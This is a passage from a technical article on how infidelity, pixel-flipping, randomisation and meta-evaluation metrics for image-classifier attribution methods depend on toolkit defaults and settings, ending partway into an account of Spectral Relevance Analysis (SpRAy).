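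Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people see what a model relies on. They trained two models on pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied only on the animal and the other only on the caption. Sixteen participants tried to tell from explanations which half a model used. They were right 47 per cent of the time with plain gradients, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, 53 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 88 per cent with the attribution that minimised infidelity.

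The infidelity scores fell in the same order, from 0.55 for plain gradients to zero for the last attribution. But each percentage comes from only 32 answers, so the first three results differ by one answer each and are close to chance. The experiment's perturbations also removed one half of the picture or the other, which is the distinction participants had to make. The result is therefore better evidence for infidelity with well-chosen perturbations than for infidelity with a toolkit's defaults.

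### One digit, three methods, four implementations

Le and colleagues chose infidelity because more toolkits implemented it than any other metric. They used one image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the classifier from Yeh and colleagues' study. They computed three attribution maps in Quantus, using Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based way of estimating SHAP values) and Saliency (the plain gradient map). They scored the maps with Yeh and colleagues' original code and with Quantus, Captum and InterpretDL (a library for the PaddlePaddle framework), all at default settings. They left out a fourth toolkit, XAI-Bench, because it did not specify its input format and would have needed a lot of adaptation.

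| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

Every implementation ranks Integrated Gradients first, GradientSHAP second and Saliency last, but the gaps between methods differ greatly from one implementation to another. Quantus's scores suggest that Saliency is far worse than the other two, while Captum's suggest that it is only slightly worse than GradientSHAP.

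Le and colleagues describe the correlation among the toolkits as relatively strong. The values in their table give a correlation of only 0.65 to 0.70 between Captum and each of the other toolkits. The other pairs all correlate above 0.99, but because the table compares three methods, this mainly reflects one very high score for Saliency in each row.

### Why the size of the score means little

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default perturbations. A linear model shows how large this effect can be. Let f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, so that subtracting I lowers the output by exactly Σᵢ wᵢIᵢ. Suppose an attribution gives each feature the score wᵢ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is its error. The predicted fall is then wrong by Σᵢ dᵢIᵢ, and squaring and averaging this gives

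INFD = E[(Σᵢ dᵢIᵢ)²] = dᵀSd

Making every perturbation ten times larger multiplies every entry of S, and therefore the score, by 100, even though the model and the attribution have not changed.

If the perturbations are independent noise with standard deviation σ, the score is σ² times the sum of the squared errors. BEExAI, another evaluation toolkit, sets σ to 0.003 by default. XAI-Units' *metrics* page lists a perturbation function named after the standard normal distribution, which has a σ of 1. If the function works as its name implies, the same attribution of a linear model would score about 111,000 times as high with it as with BEExAI's default noise.

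An infidelity of zero means that the attribution exactly predicts how the model's output changes under every tested perturbation. Other values need a reference point to be interpreted. CrucibleXAI, a small explanation library, returns a verbal rating such as "Excellent" with each score, but the meaning of any fixed boundary between ratings would depend on the size of the perturbations.

In a real network, curvature adds to the error, so even the best attribution usually has some infidelity. The formula dᵀSd is then an approximation that is more accurate for smaller perturbations.

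### How the order can change

The toolkits' perturbations can differ in size and in which features they change most. For a linear model, a difference in size alone multiplies every attribution's score by the same factor, so the order changes only if the perturbations also favor different features. Suppose attribution A is wrong by (1, 0) and attribution B by (0, 2).

| Perturbations | S | Infidelity of A | Infidelity of B |
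|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large for both features | identity | 1 | 4 |
| Three times as large for feature 1 | diag(9, 1) | 9 | 4 |

A is better in the first row and B in the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. By their definition, infidelity computed with two different sets of perturbations can be two different criteria. They argue that the intended use of an explanation should help justify which perturbations to test, since the general idea of faithfulness does not determine the choice.

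Perturbations also differ in which features change together. Noise can change each pixel independently, while a patch changes a group of neighbouring pixels together. If two pixels change independently, each by a typical amount of 1, errors of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give a score of 2. If the two pixels always change together, the first pair of errors gives a score of 4 and the second gives 0, because its errors cancel.

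Taking absolute values, as the usual saliency map does, may be one reason why Saliency did so badly in Quantus, which uses patches. In a linear model, this step leaves positive weights correct but turns a weight of −3 into +3, an error of +6. The errors are all zero or positive, so they add up across a patch instead of cancelling. Le and colleagues do not state whether their Saliency map used absolute values, so this explanation needs testing.

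### What the defaults contain

The toolkits' documentation and code from 2026 show how many choices a "default" infidelity score includes.

| Implementation | Perturbation | Number of perturbations | Rescales the attribution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' experiments | Noise around a black baseline, or removed squares | 1,000 | Yes |
| Quantus | Black patches of size 4 | 10 | No such step documented |
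| Captum | The user must supply a function | 10 | Optional, off by default |
| InterpretDL | Grey squares 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide | 1,235 for a 224-pixel square image | Yes |

InterpretDL enlarges images to 224 pixels by default. An MNIST digit is 28 pixels wide, so InterpretDL's squares would be 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide on the original digit. The squares would also show up as grey blocks on the black background, where a black patch from Quantus changes nothing.

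Captum has no default perturbation function, so it is unclear what "default settings" meant for its row in the experiment. Le and colleagues must have supplied a function, but they do not describe it. The example in Captum's documentation uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. That noise probably did not produce the score of 5,735, because with a linear model the attribution errors would need a Euclidean norm of about 25,000. Anyone trying to reproduce that row would have to guess the function.

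Rescaling probably explains much of the gap between the two rows with small scores and the two with large ones. The original code and InterpretDL first multiply the whole attribution by a factor β, chosen to make the infidelity as low as possible. With p for the predicted fall and Δ for the actual one,

β = E[pΔ] / E[p²]

After this rescaling, infidelity cannot exceed the average of Δ², which is the score of an all-zero map. Without it, infidelity has no upper limit, and an attribution with large values can score in the thousands or millions.

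Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of two attributions. For a linear model with weights (1, 2) and independent perturbations with a standard deviation of 1, the attribution (3, 6) is proportional to the weights but three times too large, while (1, 1) is closer in size but has the wrong proportions.

| Attribution | Infidelity without rescaling | Infidelity with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 20 | 0 |
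| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

Whether to rescale depends on what the scores are supposed to mean. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in output, so a threefold difference in scale is an error. Overall scale does not matter for a heatmap that only shows relative importance. Yeh and colleagues rescaled to compare methods fairly, but they mention the step only in their appendix, so a programmer who implemented their main definition exactly would leave it out.

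Infidelity also depends on which model output is used. InterpretDL uses the raw class score. Captum uses whatever the supplied function returns, and its example returns probabilities. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so infidelity computed from probabilities with rescaling could never exceed 1.

### Slopes and contributions

Infidelity needs one form of perturbation for attributions that measure slopes, such as the gradient, and another for those that measure contributions, such as gradient × input. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the slope is 2 and the contribution relative to zero is 6. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 6. Infidelity compares this drop with the perturbation I multiplied by the attribution. If the software records the perturbation as I = 3, the product is correct for the slope (3 × 2 = 6) but too large for the contribution (3 × 6 = 18). If it records only that the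 feature changed, as I = 1, the product is correct for the contribution (1 × 6 = 6) but too small for the slope (1 × 2 = 2).

According to Captum's documentation, users should match the form of the perturbation to the attribution, and Captum includes a helper function for this. InterpretDL always records 1 for a changed pixel and 0 for an unchanged one, which suits attributions that are contributions. For other attributions, multiplying by β corrects the mismatch for a single feature, but not for an image whose pixels have different values.

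Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing slopes and contributions separately, but Le and colleagues put them in the same table. Saliency measures slopes, while Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP in their usual forms measure contributions. Some of Saliency's poor scores may therefore come from this mismatch. When Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the image to turn it into a contribution, its average infidelity over 50 MNIST images was 2.38, against 1.88 for Integrated Gradients, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio for the single digit under the original code was 8.3.

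### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment used one image, which is enough to prove that two toolkits can give very different values for the same metric and map. The agreement on the order of the methods is much weaker evidence, because it comes from one digit, one classifier and one metric, with a single score in each cell.

Random error could also affect the order. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, an infidelity estimate from n perturbations has a relative standard error of √(2/n), or about 45 per cent for 10 perturbations and 4.5 per cent for 1,000. Captum and Quantus both currently use 10 by default. If Le and colleagues used 10, some of the gaps in their table are small compared with this error. Captum's scores for GradientSHAP and Saliency differ by less than 5 per cent, as do Quantus's scores for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. Using the same perturbations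 for every method would remove part of the error from the comparison, but Le and colleagues do not report doing this or repeating their runs.

The software versions that Le and colleagues list are also old. Their defaults may not match those in the 2026 documentation for Quantus (0.3.1), Captum (0.5.0) and InterpretDL (2.4.1). Quantus has since reached at least version 0.6.0, which added faster batch processing to five metrics, but not to infidelity, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. Repeating the experiment today would require installing the old versions, or at least checking every default.

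### What to report

Le and colleagues advise against comparing values from different toolkits, but still see value in comparisons within one toolkit. They ask researchers to report the toolkit's version and the metric's settings along with its name, and to use several metrics. They also encourage toolkit developers to check their results against other toolkits and the original code.

Using one toolkit removes many of the differences described above, but only if the perturbations, the output and the rescaling also stay the same. It does not remove the mismatch between slopes and contributions. For Captum, reporting the version number is not enough to reproduce a score, because the most important setting is a perturbation function that the user writes. attribench, a benchmarking library, also takes its perturbations from the user. A paper that uses either library needs to include that function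 in its text or code.

Developers can use a linear model as a simple check. CrucibleXAI's documentation uses f(x, y) = 2x + 3y with the attribution (2, 3), which should have an infidelity of zero in any correct implementation. This test cannot reveal differences in the defaults, because the expected score is zero for every choice of perturbation. A deliberately wrong attribution, such as (3, 3), would reveal them. Its error is (1, 0), so a toolkit that does not rescale should return the average squared perturbation of the first feature. Two toolkits that return 0.000009 and 1 for this second test will not give comparable scores for a neural network.

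A usable entry in a methods section could read, "We computed infidelity in Quantus 0.6.0 with black patches of size 4 and 1,000 perturbations per image, using the same random seed for every method. We used the raw score of the predicted class and signed attributions measured as contributions, with no rescaling."

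## How metric settings change the ranking of explanation methods

Reporting every setting makes a metric score repeatable, but the conclusion researchers draw from it can still depend on those settings. If a paper finds that method A explains a classifier better than method B, readers need to know whether A would also score better with other reasonable settings. Most of the evidence concerns pixel flipping, a popular faithfulness metric with several settings that have no agreed value.

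### How pixel flipping works

To remove a feature, the software replaces it with a placeholder, such as black, and runs the model again. If x₍ₖ₎ is the input without the k most important of its n features, the outputs f(x₍₀₎), f(x₍₁₎), …, f(x₍ₙ₎) form a curve, and their average can serve as the score:

PF = (1/(n + 1)) · Σₖ f(x₍ₖ₎), for k from 0 to n

Many programs report the area under the curve instead. According to *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), a smaller area means the explanation was better at finding the relevant features, since removing them made the output fall sooner.

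*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes four choices the user must make: how many features to replace at each step, what to replace them with, whether to normalise the attributions, and how to turn the curve into a single number. Some researchers use the correlation between the outputs and the summed attributions of the removed features instead of the area under the curve. This correlation depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Localisation metrics usually have at most one setting.

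The point where the curve stops also affects the ranking. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three attribution methods and found that Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but that the decline then stalled. Stopping early therefore favours Integrated Gradients. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, scored pixel flipping at cut-offs of 5 and 20, in a version where higher is better. Integrated Gradients beat one variant of guided backpropagation at 5 (0.262 against 0.240) but lost to it at 20 (1.851 against 2.091).

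### The replacement value

Even for a linear model, the replacement value can reverse the order of two explanations. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is a two-pixel image with values 1 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the pixels scores of 2 and 2.4, so pixel 2 ranks first. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the scores are 1 and 0.9, so pixel 1 ranks first.

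The output starts at 4.4. Once both pixels are gone, it is the same for either order, so only the step in between matters.

| Replacement | Output without pixel 1 | Output without pixel 2 | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2.4 | 2.0 | Black baseline |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | Grey baseline |

Each explanation ranks highest when the metric replaces pixels with the baseline used to compute that explanation. A paper that computes Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and then evaluates it by turning pixels black therefore gives it an advantage over methods that use a different baseline.

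Wickstrøm and colleagues report a reversal in the ranking of three real explanation methods on MNIST digits after changing only the pixel replacement, from uniform noise to blurring. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last when the replacement is noise and first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in the literature, so either half of the table could have appeared alone in a paper without seeming unusual.

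Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They used nine attribution methods and three dummy maps that don't depend on the model to explain 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images, then scored the maps with 14 metrics from Quantus. For the faithfulness metrics, they compared four ways to replace pixels: black, white, random values between 0 and 1, and random values between the lowest and highest in the image or patch.

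Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of method pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For pixel flipping on ImageNet, τ between the rankings from two ways of replacing pixels was sometimes below 0.2. At 0.2, the two rankings order 40 per cent of method pairs differently. Each score was an average over 2,000 images, so a few unusual photographs are unlikely to be the cause. But τ gives equal weight to every reversal, however small the difference in scores, and some of these methods may have had nearly equal scores.

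Selectivity, a version of pixel flipping that removes whole patches, was much more stable, with τ always above 0.85. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several replacement values when comparing methods by faithfulness.

### Removal order and patch size

The software can also start with the least important features. If the explanation is good, the output then stays high for as long as possible. This test and the one that starts with the most important features can give different results if the model has more than one way to reach its answer.

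A hypothetical classifier adds 0.6 to its "car" score if it detects at least one headlight and 0.4 if it detects wheels. The photograph shows two headlights and wheels. For each of three explanations, the table lists the classifier's scores as the explanation's features are removed one at a time, with the average in brackets.

| Explanation, from most to least important | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Least important removed first (higher is better) |
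|---|---|---|
| A: headlight, headlight, wheels | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 (0.60) | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 (0.55) |
| B: headlight, wheels, headlight | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 (0.65) | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 (0.65) |
| C: wheels, headlight, headlight | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 (0.55) | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 (0.60) |

Explanation B ranks worst when the most important feature is removed first and best when the least important feature is removed first. Removing its top feature, one headlight, doesn't lower the classifier's score, because the classifier can use the other headlight. When the least important features go first, B does well because the features it ranks highest, one headlight and the wheels, are enough for a full score.

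Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found equally drastic reversals with real methods. They filled the removed areas with either content from a random training image or plausible content generated by a diffusion model.

| Filling | Removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |
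| Training image | Least important | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |

Integrated Gradients ranks first or last depending on two metric settings that are unrelated to the method. LRP always ranks above Saliency, so a paper comparing only those two would have found a stable ranking.

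The main trade-off in choosing a patch size is between computation and detail. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and removing them one at a time would take as many runs of the model. Wickstrøm and colleagues add that changing one or a few pixels at a time can fool a network the way deliberately harmful pixel changes do. Large patches avoid this but produce a coarse curve, which makes it harder to tell methods apart.

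Patch size can also affect the ranking. Stassin and colleagues removed 224 scattered pixels per step in pixel flipping and patches of 14 × 14 pixels in Selectivity. Although the two metrics share the same idea, their rankings were significantly correlated on CIFAR-10 (τ = 0.79) but not on ImageNet.

### Images unlike the training data

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the pixel-flipping curve mixes two effects. The model's output changes because the removed pixels carried information, and also because images with holes are unlike the training data. Only the first effect is relevant to the explanation.

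To measure how much altered images disrupt a model, Blücher and colleagues remove superpixels in random order and average the probability that the model still gives to the original class. A higher average means less disruption. The choice of filling for the removed superpixels affected this average most, with an interquartile range of 0.188, followed by the number of superpixels (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the superpixels (0.037).

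The filling that replaces hidden parts of an image can affect some networks much more than others. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 classifiers with different training. When plain-coloured patches covered much of the image, the standard version soon lost confidence, while the other, trained on heavily altered images, still confidently recognised the object. People therefore can't judge by eye which filling is suitable. Realistic fillings can also be unsuitable, because a diffusion model may paint a duck where a dog used to be.

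One remedy researchers have tried is to train the network on images with missing parts, but this takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network is no longer the one that needed explaining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) introduced a benchmark called ROAD to reduce both the computation and the conflicts between rankings. The shape of a removed area can reveal what was there. For example, if an explanation marks a bird exactly and the software paints that area grey, the silhouette still shows a bird. ROAD fills each gap with a noisy mixture of the surrounding pixels to make the outline harder to see.

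*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids holes by generating pictures of artificial birds, from which the software can leave out a whole part such as the beak. This works only for models trained on such pictures. The right replacement colour also varies between kinds of data. Black may suit photographs but not MNIST digits, which have a black background. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten metrics on three remote-sensing datasets because most metrics were designed for ordinary photographs and may not suit other images.

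Blücher and colleagues propose the symmetric relevance gain as a remedy. It measures the gap between the curves obtained by removing the least important features first and the most important features first. Filling in the removed features causes general damage that lowers both curves, so much of it cancels. They report that the measure ranked explanation methods consistently across 40 ways of removing features.

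Subtraction doesn't work in every case. In the two-pixel model with black as the replacement, the explanation that ranks pixel 2 first has a gap of 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 at the middle step, and the other has a gap of −0.4. With grey, the gaps are −0.1 and 0.1, so the order still reverses. Subtraction can remove the effects of general damage without identifying which reference value is right.

### Random maps that beat real explanations

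A map of random numbers should score badly on any metric that measures faithfulness. Stassin and colleagues tested metrics with three dummy explanations: a random map, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre. On ResNet-50, the random map ranked well under both Pixel flipping and Selectivity. Under another faithfulness metric, the bright spot ranked best or worst depending on the dataset. No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies badly on every model and dataset.

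Selectivity was the metric whose results changed little with the replacement value. Its rankings were therefore stable, but random numbers ranked high in them.

Zimmermann and Loho (2026) propose new attribution methods, including SplitCAM, and compare them with older ones on the VGG-16 classifier. Their results show that the problem persists. The table gives some of their scores.

| Method | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, cut-off 20 (higher is better) | Attribution localisation (higher is better) |
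|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 3.570 | 1.585 | 0.425 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.838 | 1.851 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 5.214 | 1.217 | 0.499 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.955 | 1.245 | 0.564 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 2.792 | 2.474 | 0.576 |
| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 4.720 | 1.794 | 0.651 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 2.727 | 2.404 | 0.563 |

The random map beats Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Grad-CAM++ on Selectivity, and also beats Occlusion and Grad-CAM++ on pixel flipping. It comes last only on localisation, where the software removes nothing from the image. A likely reason for its good results is that random removal scatters holes over the whole picture, while removal guided by a smooth map takes out one compact region and leaves the rest intact. Stassin and colleagues similarly note that speckled gradient maps usually score better than smooth maps, and suggest using faithfulness metrics only to compare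 methods that produce similar-looking maps.

Zimmermann and Loho say their methods improve on the state of the art across metric categories. In their VGG-16 table, one version of SplitCAM has the best localisation score and another has the best Selectivity score, but LayerCAM has the best pixel-flipping score. The SplitCAM version with the best localisation score scores worse than a random map on Selectivity.

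### Choosing settings to favour a method

A researcher who knows about these reversals can exploit them. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. In what they call intra-manipulation, someone searches a list of accepted settings for the one that gives a favoured method its best score. In inter-manipulation, the search also tries to make the competitors look bad. If F(e, a) is the score of explanation e under setting a, with higher scores better, and m is the favoured method, the search maximises

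F(eₘ, a) − Σ F(eⱼ, a), summed over every other method j

Lower scores are better in the MNIST example, so the objective subtracts a method's own score from the sum of the other two. For LRP, this gives 20.23 + 23.94 − 25.19 = 18.98 with noise and 22.96 + 24.87 − 19.31 = 28.52 with blur, so someone promoting LRP would choose blur. For Saliency, the values are 28.90 with noise and 21.22 with blur, so someone promoting Saliency would choose noise. Either person could cite earlier papers that used the same setting.

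This shows that manipulation is possible but does not show that it is common. A team could also choose a favourable setting without intending to mislead, for example by trying two replacements and keeping the one whose results "made sense".

To guard against this, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings instead of one. In the MNIST example, averaging the ranks over noise and blur would put Saliency first (1.5), ahead of LRP (2) and KernelSHAP (2.5). But someone still has to choose the settings, and that choice can change the ranking. If the list contained noise and three slightly different blurs that all gave the same order, LRP would come first (1.5), ahead of Saliency (1.75). Fixing the list before the experiment would make it harder to favour one method.

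### The dispute over the randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues' parameter-randomisation test (2018) measures how similar a map stays when random weights replace the trained ones. The test led to strong claims about which methods fail, and then to rebuttals. Although it removes no pixels, its results still depend on normalisation, the order in which the layers are randomised and the measure of similarity, according to studies cited by Seth and Sankarapu (2025) in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*.

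Taking absolute values of attributions before comparing them can decide the result of a randomisation test. Suppose an image has the pixel values (1, 1, 0, 0), and randomising the model's weights changes the gradient from (2, −1, 3, −2) to (−2, 1, −1, 4). Gradient × input then changes from (2, −1, 0, 0) to (−2, 1, 0, 0). The correlation between these maps is −1, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1, so taking absolute values hides a complete reversal. Black pixels always score zero under this method, so the absolute map of a handwritten digit on a black background keeps the digit's outline whatever the weights are.

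The effect of normalisation depends on the similarity measure. Suppose randomisation shrinks a map from (10, 5) to (0.1, 0.05). If the test compares the sizes of scores, the difference between the raw maps is large. After the software divides each map by its highest value, both are (1, 0.5) and the difference is zero. Shrinking the map doesn't affect a correlation, with or without normalisation.

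Binder and colleagues raised a deeper objection to the order in which the test randomises layers. It usually starts at the output and works downwards, so the lower layers keep their trained weights at first. Suppose that, for one photograph, these layers produce two signals with strengths 10 and 1, and the top layer adds them with weights of similar size. Replacing those weights with random ones of similar size will usually leave the stronger signal dominant. A faithful map should then highlight much the same pixels as before, but the test would penalise it for changing so little.

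A useless method can also score well on the test. Stassin and colleagues' random map did, because it is filled with new random numbers each time and so changes whether or not the network does.

In 2024 a team including Anna Hedström, a developer of Quantus, proposed revised tests. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces chance differences. Another randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, instead of measuring similarity. A random map does not score well on this test because it is as disordered before randomisation as afterwards.

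The objection about layer order doesn't apply once every layer is random. If a signed map still looks the same then, it contains little information about what the network learned. Partial randomisation supports much weaker conclusions. If the maps from two methods both change, a difference in their similarity scores is poor evidence that one method explains better.

### Testing the metrics themselves

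*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a metric behaves sensibly, since there are no correct explanations to check it against. The accompanying software, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. When the noise is minor and leaves the predicted class unchanged, a good metric should give similar scores and rankings. When the noise is disruptive and changes the predicted class, the scores should get worse.

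MetaQuantus computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the average p-value of a Wilcoxon test that compares scores before and after minor noise
- one minus the corresponding p-value for disruptive noise
- the share of methods that keep their rank after minor noise
- the share of scores that get worse after disruptive noise

Their average is the meta-consistency score. The table shows some ImageNet results, averaged over the tests with noisy images and noisy weights.

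| Metric | Meta-consistency | Ranks kept after minor noise | Scores worse after disruptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Parameter randomisation | 0.697 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Pointing game (localisation) | 0.537 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

This experiment compared three attribution methods. Ordering them at random each time would preserve each method's rank a third of the time, so faithfulness correlation did no better than chance. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Hedström and colleagues suggest that it reacts little to disruption because the object often fills so much of the picture that even a poor map's highest-scoring pixel lands on it.

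The overall score is harder to interpret than its 0-to-1 scale suggests. If minor noise moves a metric's scores up and down without a trend, the p-value is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. Even a metric that behaves perfectly could therefore get about 0.5 on the first of the four numbers, and most of the metrics in the ImageNet experiment did.

Pixel flipping has the highest average in that experiment, although its rankings can reverse with the replacement value. These results are consistent because the benchmark disturbs the image and the network while keeping the metric's settings fixed. A high score therefore suggests that rankings will hold under small changes to the image or the weights, but it is not evidence that they will hold when the replacement value changes from black to blur.

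A metric could even achieve high meta-consistency without using the explanation at all. One that returned only the probability of the originally predicted class would barely change under minor noise, would almost always fall under disruptive noise, and would keep all explanation methods tied. Its meta-consistency could reach about 0.88, well above that of every metric in the table. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable metric need not be valid, because it can give consistent results without measuring what it is supposed to measure.

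Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow another reliability check from psychological testing. They treat each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measure agreement with Krippendorff's α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and an α near 0 means a method's average rank does little to predict its rank on the next image. They regard reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

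### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A pixel-flipping score of 0.4 may be excellent for one image and mediocre for another, since some predictions collapse whatever the software removes. Researchers often subtract the score of a random map to allow for this, but a single random map is a noisy reference. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, subtract the score of the inverse explanation instead. This contains the same values in reverse order, so the most important feature gets the lowest value. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). If q is the quality metric, the quality gap estimate is

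QGE(e) = q(e) − q(e_inverse)

The calculation requires only two runs of the metric, the same number as a comparison with one random map. Eiras-Franco and colleagues intend a positive value to mean that an explanation is better than average for that prediction.

The method was tested on two small tabular datasets with ten and nine features, few enough to score every possible feature ordering (3,628,800 and 362,880). Kendall's τ between the rescaled scores and the original pixel-flipping scores was 0.70 and 0.74, respectively. Subtracting random scores matched this agreement only when more than six random explanations were averaged.

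The gains varied on larger problems. With superpixels of 32 × 32 pixels on ImageNet, the inverse raised τ by 0.11 to 0.15 compared with one random map, depending on the network. With single pixels the gain was 0.02 to 0.04, and for faithfulness correlation it was close to zero. On one of two image datasets, the inverse raised pixel flipping's meta-consistency from 0.579 to 0.801 but barely changed that of two localisation metrics. Hedström co-wrote the inverse-explanation paper, the manipulation study and both toolkits, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

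A τ of 0.70 also means that rescaling reverses the order of about 15 per cent of pairs, as it does for B and C in the car classifier example. Eiras-Franco and colleagues use a version of pixel flipping that removes the least important features first, which gives B 0.65, C 0.60 and A 0.55. The inverse of A (headlight, headlight, wheels) is C (wheels, headlight, headlight), and the inverse of B has the same form as B. The quality gaps are therefore 0.05 for C, 0 for B and −0.05 for A. B ranks first under the original metric, but rescaling makes it look exactly average and puts C first.

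For pixel flipping, this calculation is the same as Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain, because reversing the explanation also reverses the order of removal. It therefore has the same weakness when two replacement values favour different explanations. An explanation and its inverse always have opposite gaps, so the gaps would be centred on zero even if q measured nothing useful.

Neither MetaQuantus nor the inverse can establish that a high-scoring explanation is correct. That would require cases with a known answer, which artificial datasets provide only in part. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes one such benchmark, which identifies the objects that should matter for an answer but not the ones a trained network used. Hedström and colleagues note that only perfect knowledge of the model would provide truly correct labels.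 Even that may not be enough to rank explanations. The car classifier's formula is completely known, but whether B or C explains it better depends on whether the user wants a small set of features that is enough for the prediction or the features whose loss would do the most harm.

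## Clustering explanations across a whole dataset

Papers usually show a few hand-picked heatmaps. These can score well on quality metrics and still miss a pattern in the model's behavior that appears only on other images. Analyzing the whole dataset can reveal such patterns, even ones nobody thought to look for.

### What a handful of heatmaps can miss

PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures carry a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, and that one classifier relied on this tag. Someone who inspects the heatmaps of five random horse pictures has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no tag. If a cue appears in only 2 per cent of a class, someone who inspects 50 random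 heatmaps still has a 36 per cent chance of missing it.

Authors don't usually choose example heatmaps at random. A tidy heatmap makes a better figure, and a reader who expects the classifier to use the horse may not notice a bright patch in the corner. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) call this investigator bias in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They point out that it also affects global methods that test for a concept someone has named in advance, since a test for sensitivity to stripes cannot reveal that a model relies on a watermark.

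Explaining every sample removes the choice of which samples to explain. It also lets a paper report how many attribution maps of horse images highlight the tag, instead of showing only three examples. The researcher still chooses the analysis settings and which clusters to show, so selective reporting is still possible.

### The steps of Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy for this purpose. Researchers usually run it on one class at a time. In their 2026 article, Anders and colleagues describe a version with the following steps:

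1. Compute an attribution map for every sample in the class, usually with LRP.
2. Shrink the maps by pooling neighbouring pixels, bring them to a common size and normalise them.
3. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours, the k maps that are most similar to it under some distance measure.
4. Write the links as a matrix A, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other. Put the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the Laplacian L = D − A.
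5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them in ascending order and look for an eigengap, a sudden jump after a few values near zero.
6. Use the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the maps (the spectral embedding), and run an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means on them.
7. Draw the embedding in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that try to keep similar items close together.
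8. Inspect the clusters by eye, starting with small, dense ones that lie apart from the rest.

The Laplacian is useful because of an identity. If v assigns one number to each map, then

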